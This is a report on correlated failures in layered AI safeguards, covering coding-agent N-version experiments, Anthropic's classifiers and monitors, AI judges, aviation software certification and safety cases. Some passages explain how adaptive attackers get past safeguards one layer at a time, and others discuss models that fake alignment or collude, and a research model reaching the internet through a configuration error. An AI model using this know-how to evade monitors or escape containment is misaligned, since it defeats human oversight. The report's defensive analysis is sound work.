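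In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, and that two different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. The UCLA team had not published a test of whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had run such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures.

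The critics may have been right that a stricter process would produce fewer faults, which the experiment had not tried to measure. But they had no evidence that it would make the remaining failures independent. Knight and Leveson had also claimed less than their critics suggested. Their data showed that voting helped, and they did not conclude that it was useless. On average, a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about 1. In the beta-factor model, the observed rates correspond to a beta of roughly 6 percent.

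Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used various combinations of coding agents, models and programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

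Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 to 131, compared with a cut of about 94 percent for the students' programs. More than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures at all, so a minority of groups produced all the failures.

Other AI-written code shows a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30 percent.

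### Anthropic's four layers

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse, mainly to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

- **Access controls** would match the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted safety tester could get an exemption.
- **Real-time classifiers** would check requests and answers as they passed through the system.
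- **Later monitoring** would examine conversations in more detail, with slower and more capable models.
- **Rapid response** would find and repair weaknesses that got past everything else.

Anthropic put a version of this into use with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the classifiers are language models. Staff wrote down which uses to allow and which to block, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added monitoring after the fact, rewards for outsiders who reported serious weaknesses, and contractors who watched public forums and black markets for ways around the protections.

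Multiplying the four miss rates would be a mistake because the layers do not all act on the same request at the same time. Only the model's refusal training and the real-time classifiers can stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it. Monitoring can discover afterward that something got through, and rapid response can prevent a repeat. Access controls partly reduce protection, since they remove some of the classifiers' restrictions for trusted users. The barriers do different jobs, as in the original sense of defense in depth, but a single request meets fewer of them than the number of layers suggests.

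The layers could also fail together from a common cause. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it elsewhere without classifiers, monitoring or access controls. If Anthropic overlooked a dangerous use when writing its list, both the classifiers and the monitors might miss it, much as several students overlooked the same point of geometry. Language models also do much of the checking, and they may misjudge the same requests.

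Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists measures the company might take if its protections proved too easy to defeat, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity and simple filters that match patterns of text. These would add diversity to the safeguards, as the backup software did on the space shuttle.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment methods

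Unlike filters and monitors, which operate outside a model, alignment methods work on the model itself. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether different alignment methods would fail under the same conditions. If ten methods each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10 percent if they always fail together.

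Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions included a sudden jump in ability, models that pretend to share their developers' goals, AI systems that collude, and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce.

Three of the cheapest methods were vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the answers they prefer. In the second, an AI system does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They share these weaknesses partly because they all build on the usual way of training language models. A developer that uses all three may therefore have much less protection than it appears to have.

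The most promising pair was debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Debate might expose a model that pretends to be aligned, and representation engineering might work when the debaters collude. Together they covered every condition except dangerous generalization, in which a model behaves well in training but badly in new situations. But under most of the other conditions only one of the two would still work, so developers would need further methods to have a second layer against each kind of failure.

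This analysis relies on judgment about future systems, and it classes each weakness only as present, absent or unclear, which is too coarse to estimate beta. Some of the judgments are also unsettled. In their table, Dung and Mai rate one method, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in their text they warn that it may be prone to both. The work is most useful as a checklist that developers can use to see which existing weaknesses a new method would cover.

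### How much AI judges overlap

Other researchers have measured how often safeguards fail together. Yang studied checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The test set had 560 actions the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5 percent of these actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1 percent of cases. Both missed it in 5.2 percent, which corresponds to a beta of about 46 percent.

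Yang got much better results by combining a judge with a different kind of check, a list of 174 text patterns that used no AI. The list missed more dangerous actions than the judge did, but the two together missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. The list worked less well outside the areas it was written for, where it alone missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions.

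Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the stack. Adding rules for cloud services cut the list's misses by a fifth, but a group of three judges would have caught all of those additional actions anyway. A developer who tested only the list would have reported progress without seeing this overlap.

Human reviewers complicate the count further. One judge seemed to miss only 1.4 percent of dangerous actions, largely because it passed many doubtful cases to a person. Without that review, it missed 9.8 percent.

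Judges' errors may overlap because some cases are hard for any system, or because the judges learned from similar data and methods. Yang could not separate these causes, and estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 percent. Using similar models seems to make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between models that are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

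Better models would still make better judges, but a pair of judges might improve less than each judge does alone. Suppose each judge's miss rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, while beta rises from 20 to 50 percent. Each judge then misses one-fifth as often, but the pair's joint miss rate only falls from about 2.6 percent to 1 percent.

### An opponent who adapts

Yang's test actions were fixed in advance, and nobody was adjusting them to get past the checks. Real attackers can try again. If a stack misses 1 attempt in a million, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it misses 1 in 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. Anyone who succeeds can repeat the attack or share it.

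An attacker may also be able to learn about the layers separately. A random fault has to get past all three at once, which happens once in a million cases if they are independent. An attacker who could work on them one at a time might need about 100 attempts for each, which would add up to around 300 instead of multiplying to a million.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against attacks that adapted to them. One safeguard, a separate model that checked requests and answers, reduced the attack success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent. Five of the other six made no clear difference when used alone. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the checking model 19 percent of the time. A safeguard's miss rate against one kind of attack may therefore be a poor predictor of its miss rate against another.

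Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any two safeguards failed independently. They also could not attribute the overlap in failures to a shared design, because two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model overlapped about as much. They used two small, older models, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Their experiment also showed that false alarms accumulate as layers are added, because any one layer can refuse a harmless request. Measurements of the separate safeguards suggested that the stack would refuse 60 percent of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83 percent. A developer facing complaints about that many refusals would be under pressure to loosen the safeguards.

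### What imperfect layers can still do

People have bypassed the safeguards on many AI models, including some of Anthropic's. Defenders of layered protection reply that a safeguard can be useful even if it can be bypassed. Alotaibi and Ahmed agree that a second safeguard still helps as long as it blocks something the first lets through, though overlap between the two reduces the benefit.

Anthropic's case for its protections depends on how much effort and time an attacker would need to defeat them. The company thought it could not reliably estimate the risk of catastrophe, so it aimed to place "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It tested an earlier version of its classifiers by inviting the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, taking about 50 hours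 each on average. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to defeat.

Anthropic can often repair a weakness in its protections in one to ten days, while it expects that a weapon maker without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It estimated that a highly effective and publicly known way around those protections would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a flight computer, but protections that fail this often could still disrupt a long project, and each new attempt gives the monitors another chance to detect it.

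The argument is weaker if someone can get what they need in one session and then work from it for months. Anthropic acknowledged this possibility but thought it less likely. Delay also helps little when a single action causes the harm, as when an agent deletes a database. The barriers that act beforehand then have to work, and better detection cannot make up for weaknesses they share.

Anthropic's estimate has the advantage that the company can check it. It could record how many days each year a serious bypass was available, how long each one took to notice, and which layers missed it. After a few years, it would have something closer to the failure histories engineers use to estimate beta.

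## Design assurance levels and the certification of learned software

A new airliner starts carrying passengers before anyone has years of records on how often its software fails, so regulators judge how carefully the developers built and checked the software. A design assurance level, from A to E, sets how much care they require, with more required where a failure would do more harm. This approach works for code that people write from detailed requirements, but not for neural networks, whose behavior comes from training data. Aviation authorities have spent several years looking for a substitute.

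### From the worst failure to the level

Engineers start with an aircraft function and ask what would happen if it failed. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing after landing, which removes lift and puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. If they opened shortly before touchdown, the aircraft could drop onto the runway and break up. That failure is classified as Catastrophic, so software that could cause it on its own must meet level A. Software for the cabin reading lights might be level E.

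DO-178C, a standard that the US organization RTCA published in 2011, lists objectives for each design assurance level. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to show that software complies with their rules.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
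| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: possible injuries and much smaller safety margins | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No set amount of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount of the code |

The biggest jump is between levels D and C. At level D, developers mainly show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements. From level C upward, they must also check the detailed design and the code.

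An independent check is done by someone who did not produce the work, because a programmer who has misread a requirement will probably misread it again when writing the test. The checker may still work for the same company, so this independence is weaker than that of NASA's technical authorities.

Developers can sometimes lower the design assurance level a part needs by changing the design. If two independent parts would both have to fail before the spoilers opened in flight, one part might be level A and the other level C, or both might be level B. The regulator has to accept that the parts are independent.

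A design assurance level depends on a judgment about how severe the software's worst failure would be, and that judgment can be wrong. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that pushed the nose down, as Major in normal flight because it expected pilots to recognize and counter it. In both crashes that led to the plane's grounding, MCAS activated falsely and the pilots lost control.

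### From requirement to code to test

At the higher design assurance levels, developers must be able to trace every requirement in both directions. An aircraft requirement leads to high-level software requirements, then to detailed ones, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check it. In the other direction, every piece of code should trace back to a requirement, because code that doesn't may make the program do something no one asked for.

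Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests never run some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

Suppose the software opens the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning. The program contains one decision with three conditions:

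open = armed AND (weight on wheels OR wheels spinning)

A single test that opens the spoilers could run every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B also needs a test in which they stay closed. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which means showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers open |
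|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so that condition must have changed the result. Tests 1 and 3 isolate weight on the wheels in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate spinning wheels. If a programmer had forgotten the spinning wheels, tests 1 and 2 would both pass, but test 4 would fail. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million possible combinations, but MC/DC needs as few as 21 tests.

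All of this checks the code against the requirement, but the requirement can be wrong. In 1993, an Airbus A320 with very similar spoiler logic landed in Warsaw on a wet runway, in a crosswind, with one main wheel touching down before the other. For about nine seconds, the two main landing gear legs did not both carry enough weight, and the wheels slid on water instead of spinning up. The spoilers stayed closed, as the requirement specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

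Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, reported that no accident of a modern aircraft had come from a failure to verify software against its specification. They traced accidents involving software to requirements that did not address some hazard. Their example is MCAS, whose designers had not addressed the failure of a single sensor.

### One in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to the failure of an aircraft function, such as the spoilers opening in flight. People often mistake it for the failure rate of level A software, but nobody derived it by measuring software.

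Regulators used accident history to set the maximum rate for each catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. New designs were to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one catastrophe per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion flight hours.

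Engineers can show that hardware meets the limit by combining measured failure rates. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. Engineers have no comparable rates for software flaws, and DO-178C states that meeting a level does not imply any failure rate. They therefore usually leave software flaws out of the calculation and rely on the rigor the level requires. The Pentagon's MIL-STD-882 also assigns software a level of rigor, for much the same reason.

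Testing could not supply the missing number. If software fails at a constant rate, the chance that it runs for a given time without failing is:

chance of no failure = e^(−rate × hours)

To be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is no worse than one per billion hours, testers need to run the software for ln(20) ÷ 0.000000001, or about 3 billion hours, without a failure. Software with exactly that failure rate would have only a 5 percent chance of running that long without failing. The test would take 342,000 years on one computer. It would take 82 years on a fleet of 10,000 airliners flying ten hours a day, and those planes would be carrying passengers during the test. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software could mean starting again.

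Testers could establish a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours with 3,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on one computer. That is feasible for everyday reliability, but the most critical functions would require far too many hours of testing.

The same arithmetic prevents anyone from directly measuring how much safer a program is when it meets the 71 objectives of DO-178C's level A rather than the 62 of level C. The case for the standard is instead its long record without accidents from badly verified code, and that people can read the code and follow the reasons for it.

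### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose engineers want a network to find the runway in camera images. They can write a high-level requirement, such as detecting the runway from five kilometers away with a certain accuracy, but they can't break it down into detailed requirements because nobody knows how to describe a runway in terms of pixels. Instead, they collect labeled images, and training adjusts millions of weights until the network gives the right answers.

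No individual weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Slides on the planned standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), note that the machine develops the detailed design and that engineers cannot trace it directly to what the aircraft needs. The Aerospace Industries Association's *AI Flight Plan* (2025) observes that the training data "essentially becomes the system specification". But a set of pictures specifies the right answer only for the pictures it contains. If none of them shows a runway covered in snow, the set does not specify what the network should do with one.

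Structural coverage also stops being useful. The program that runs a neural network is short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition, so a single image can exercise nearly every statement in it, whether the network performs well or has learned nothing.

Mathematical proof can replace some of the lost evidence for small networks. Researchers have proved properties of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on avoiding collisions. Each network has only 300 neurons and a handful of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so engineers can write down what the advice should be in a given situation. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that such proofs become impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons.

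### What regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to trace data where they can no longer trace code, an approach it calls learning assurance. The developer first defines the operating domain, for instance daylight landings on paved runways in clear weather. It must then show that its data cover that domain and are labeled correctly. If the data contain no snow, the developer must add some or exclude snow from the domain. The developer must also show that the trained network performs well on images not used in training. It tests the network against small disturbances, such as glare or a dirty lens, and checks it again after moving it to the aircraft's computer.

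EASA (2026) explains this shift in a conference paper. Developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behavior fully by breaking down requirements, and they cannot separate that behavior from the data and training that produced it. EASA also sorts AI by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may work with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels. A Level 1 system that only advises pilots could still be highly critical if they had no time to check its advice.

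EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from labeled or unlabeled data, and that rules for reinforcement learning and generative AI will follow. EASA initially intends to limit how critical an AI system's job can be and to exclude systems that keep learning in service, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not published its responses by September 10 and still planned a second proposal to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

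In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The comment period closed in August. Such guidance helps developers prepare, but it is not yet a route to approval.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn in use. Engineers can assess the first kind before it flies, but the second could change after approval. The roadmap favors starting with lower-risk uses and building on industry standards. It sets no certification requirements for developers.

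The most specific document is the standard that SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, began work on in 2019. The draft they presented in August 2025 allows only supervised learning, in which the network trains on labeled examples. Training must finish before the network goes into service, and the learned part cannot be above level C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The two bodies hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due by December 31. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

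| Document | Status in late 2026 | Uses it admits | Learning it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed; not final | Levels 1 and 2, with an initial limit on criticality | From labeled or unlabeled data, then fixed |
| EASA's draft guidance | Comments closed; not final | Adds Level 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI |
| FAA roadmap | Published plan | Sets no design assurance level; lower-risk uses first | Treats fixed and continually learning systems separately |
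| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due by December 31 | Level C and below | Supervised, then fixed |

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) similarly recommends that early uses rely on methods such as supervised learning, and on models that stay fixed and work within a defined domain.

Much of the safety in these proposals comes from restricting what learned software may do. Under the SAE and EUROCAE draft, a neural network could not by itself perform a function whose failure might destroy the aircraft. It could contribute to such a function if conventional software, built to a higher assurance level, checked its output and could override it. This caution can also delay safety improvements, since EASA points out that some AI systems reduce existing risks. For example, a runway detector that prevented landings on the wrong runway could be saving lives during the time its developers spend waiting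 for a standard.

A frontier model would fail several of the draft's conditions because its training includes reinforcement learning, its input can be almost anything, and it has no defined operating domain. Engineers could still use it as a tool for building aircraft. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need separate approval if people fully and independently verify its output. A model could then write the code for an aircraft's spoilers, as long as engineers traced and tested that code as they would a human programmer's.

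### A certificate from sampling

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed in April 2026 to replace inspection of the software with a statistical test. A regulator would first publicly set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies. The developer would then have to show that the system's failure probability stays below that limit. Outsiders could repeat the test without seeing the system's internal workings, and the developer would have to repeat it after updating the system.

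The method starts with an input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the chance that a wrong answer will exceed a chosen confidence level. The method then repeats this for many pictures and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on how far that average is likely to be from the true value.

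The method has done well on small problems. On the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But for its main example, a car's emergency braking system, the proposal describes the procedure and reports no measured results.

That example also applies the aviation limit of one failure in a billion per hour to a single neural network, whereas in an aircraft the limit would apply to the whole braking function, including backups. The method also estimates failures per altered picture rather than per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every error mattered, the network could be wrong only about once in 100 trillion pictures. A real system would combine successive pictures, so many single errors would be harmless, but someone would have to work out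 how many.

The test could not establish a failure probability as low as one in a billion. Even if the network never failed, doing so with 99 percent confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion pictures using Hoeffding's inequality, or 4.6 billion by counting failures directly. Fitting a bell curve would take fewer pictures, but the curve may be wrong about rare cases even if it fits the ordinary ones well. One in a billion lies six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 would rarely contain anything beyond four.

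For a general-purpose model, the regulator would first have to define failure. Testers can check a pedestrian detector's output against what the picture shows, but a free-form answer needs a judge. If that judge wrongly rejects 1 good answer in 1,000, the measured failure rate cannot fall below about 1 in 1,000 unless people recheck the rejected answers. The regulator would also need a defined range of inputs and a rough estimate of how often each kind occurs.

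Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee often does not hold for language models, because their scores when tested with random typing errors often do not follow a bell curve. In one comparison the estimate was still close, at 94.44 percent against a true value of 94.61 percent. That error of 0.17 percentage points would be harmless in many uses, but it is 1.7 million times the aviation limit. The proposal leaves open how to govern general-purpose models.

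It also excludes deliberate attacks. This is reasonable for a braking camera, but it is a serious gap for a model whose attackers will search for any wording that works, however rare.

A more modest certificate would be practical. A regulator could list certain requests for help with weapons, define the rewordings to test, and allow 1 harmful answer in 10,000. If the model gave none in about 30,000 random samples, the developer could claim with 95 percent confidence to meet the limit. This would be useful because, in research cited by Levy and Perl, changes of format alone made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. The certificate would also improve on the EU Code, under which developers define their own acceptable risk. But it would describe the model's consistency with ordinary users, so the regulator would need separate evidence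 about attackers.

### Everyday confidence and critical confidence

In their report for a conference on AI safety frameworks held by the UK's AI Safety Institute, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a critical system needs confidence orders of magnitude greater than an everyday one. They say developers cannot get it by doing more of the same work, such as increasing testing from 3,000 hours to 3 billion. In their view, random tests and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, give very low confidence.

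Engineers developing a system such as an autopilot first describe its environment, state what it must do and look for hazards. They set safety requirements and check that these address every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it and make an overall case that it is safe. Machine learning makes specification and verification hard. A general-purpose model also makes the earlier steps hard, because they depend on where people will use it. For the same reason, the FAA certifies software only as part of an aircraft or engine.

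The argument that critical systems need different methods is convincing, but the aviation number would have to be applied to AI with care. Bloomfield and Rushby give a failure rate of one in a billion per hour as an example of what extreme risks require. A million copies of a model running at once would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. The same limit that allows practically no catastrophes from a function on an airliner over the lifetime of its fleet would then allow eight or nine a year from the model. A regulator would therefore have to set the limit for all the copies together.

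Running many copies also produces evidence faster. The million copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, which no airline fleet could do. But the developer would gather most of that evidence after release, and it would count only if someone noticed every failure. The developer might also replace the model within those four months. Ordinary use is also weak evidence of what would happen with the first user who has the skill and intention to cause a disaster.

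Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments from design where possible. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain the right material, and that is more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an AI agent with no access to a company's bank account cannot pay a forged invoice, even if it mistakes the invoice for a real one.

Where a model must have dangerous access, they recommend a guard, a simpler component that checks what the model does and can stop it. A guard helps most when checking an action is easier than choosing it. An agent that runs a chemical plant might have to weigh hundreds of measurements, while its guard would only have to keep the pressure below a limit. Engineers could write the guard as conventional software, then trace and test it to a high assurance level, so their confidence would not depend on understanding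 the model.

This would require someone to specify each critical use, even though the model itself has no fixed specification. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers of general-purpose models work with application builders and study representative uses in detail. The developer could then state which claims about the model it can support, such as how often it ignores an instruction, and the application builder could design the application so that it does not rely on anything else about the model.

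The approach is weaker against misuse. Aviation regulators certify functions that designers chose to include in an aircraft, but a frontier model may be able to help with weapons even though its developer never intended it to. The developer would have to specify what the model must never do, and no simple component can recognize every dangerous answer. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby compared making a model safe by adjusting the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Anthropic's separate classifiers are closer to a guard, but their behavior is no easier to trace to requirements because they are also language models.

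Containment is a better candidate for aviation methods. The barrier between a model in training and the internet is mostly conventional software, and people can write down what it must do, such as block all outgoing traffic except to listed addresses. Engineers could trace that requirement to the code and have someone else test it. DO-178C also covers configuration files, which matters because OpenAI's research model reached the internet through a configuration error. The standard assumes that nothing is trying to get out, so a developer would have to add tests by skilled attackers, as OpenAI did before it resumed training.

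## Safety cases and the charge of borrowed vocabulary

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it later spread to railways, oil platforms and military aircraft. Some developers of frontier models now promise safety cases too. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse them of keeping the name but changing its meaning, so that officials may approve AI systems that do not meet the standards the name implies.

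### Claim, argument, evidence, defeater

Before safety cases, designers mostly had to show that a product followed set design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question this approach, because a designer could follow the rules without examining whether the whole system was safe. With a safety case, the developer has to argue that the system is safe, and the reviewer assumes it is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

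Suppose an aircraft has a hot-air pipe running through a bay near a fuel tank. The engineers claim that the risk of fire in the bay is acceptably low on patrol flights, including those that refuel in the air. They argue that a fire needs fuel and heat in the same place, and that the crew could put out any that started. They support each part with evidence, then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail.

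| Part of the argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cannot collect in the bay | Leak records | Fuel may overflow during refueling |
| The pipe cannot ignite fuel | Temperatures measured on its insulation | Part of the pipe may be exposed |
| The crew can put out a fire | Tests of the extinguishers | The bay may have no extinguisher |

The engineers can answer a defeater by presenting new evidence, changing the design, or narrowing the claim, for instance by banning refueling in the air until they fix the overflow. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claim. A record of 500 flights without a leak supports it only if inspectors would have noticed a leak and enough of those flights involved refueling.

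Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. About three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this form by 2014.

### The Nimrod's safety case

All three defeaters in the table probably applied to Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during mid-air refueling and reached an exposed hot pipe. The fire started in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression system.

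The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years later. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He called the safety case, which should have caught the danger, "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The pipe that probably started the fire was in both groups. At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.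 The Ministry of Defence's project team then rated the fire risk tolerable.

Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, much as NASA's managers were reassured by shuttles that had survived foam strikes. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation. The ministry's logistics organization was also trying to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years.

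The Nimrod team had advantages that AI developers lack. Its engineers knew that fuel can ignite on a 400-degree pipe, they had decades of records on the aircraft, and regulations required a safety case. But the people who wrote and approved the safety case treated it as paperwork.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called this "paper safety". He told an audience of nuclear engineers that consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft often wrote its safety case, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and produced diagrams yards long. Few people at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the argument was any good. An earlier inquiry into the rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar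 complaints, including one railway inspector's testimony that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

Haddon-Cave wanted military safety cases to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In a December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent aviation regulator. The ministry later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

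The pressures behind the failure persist. In *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, which the NAD Group published for the 20th anniversary, the defense equipment organization's engineering director acknowledged "significant resource challenges" but said they must not distract from delivering safe equipment. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017.

### How the form reached frontier AI

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI set out how a safety case for a frontier model might work. The developer would write it, an internal or outside reviewer would examine it, and a board or regulator would use it to decide whether to release the model. Buhl and colleagues also wanted developers to justify their safety frameworks. A developer would have to show that its model was below a capability threshold and explain why a model below that threshold was safe enough.

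One sample safety case concerned a model open to anyone with a free account. The claim was that the model's chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths was below 1 in 10 million a year. The argument was that the model was not capable enough to cause such harm, and the evidence included capability tests, attacks by outside testers and a forecast of later improvements. It included a buffer for a year of expected progress in tools and prompting, and for additional training using more than 10 percent of the original computing power. Once improvements had used up that buffer, the developer would need a new case.

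The sample is useful partly because it shows the large gap between the evidence and the claim. If a model fails a dangerous task 300 times in a row, testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that it succeeds less than about 1 percent of the time. To support a claim of 1 in 10 million a year, they would also have to estimate how many people would try, what else those people would need, and what might stop them. Buhl and colleagues offered the sample only as an illustration and did not claim such a case would be sound.

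The idea spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research program in 2024, and its researchers published sketches of cases for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google both mentioned safety cases in their frameworks.

In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google requires a safety case to supplement the assessment of residual risk when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. The internal body that decides whether to accept that risk also considers the safety case. Google may update the case after incidents or other evidence from use, and any material change goes back to that body. This should make the case less likely to be forgotten than the Nimrod's. But Google requires it only once a model has reached a critical level, so the company may have made the main design decisions before anyone starts writing the case.

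### Safety for a use and a setting

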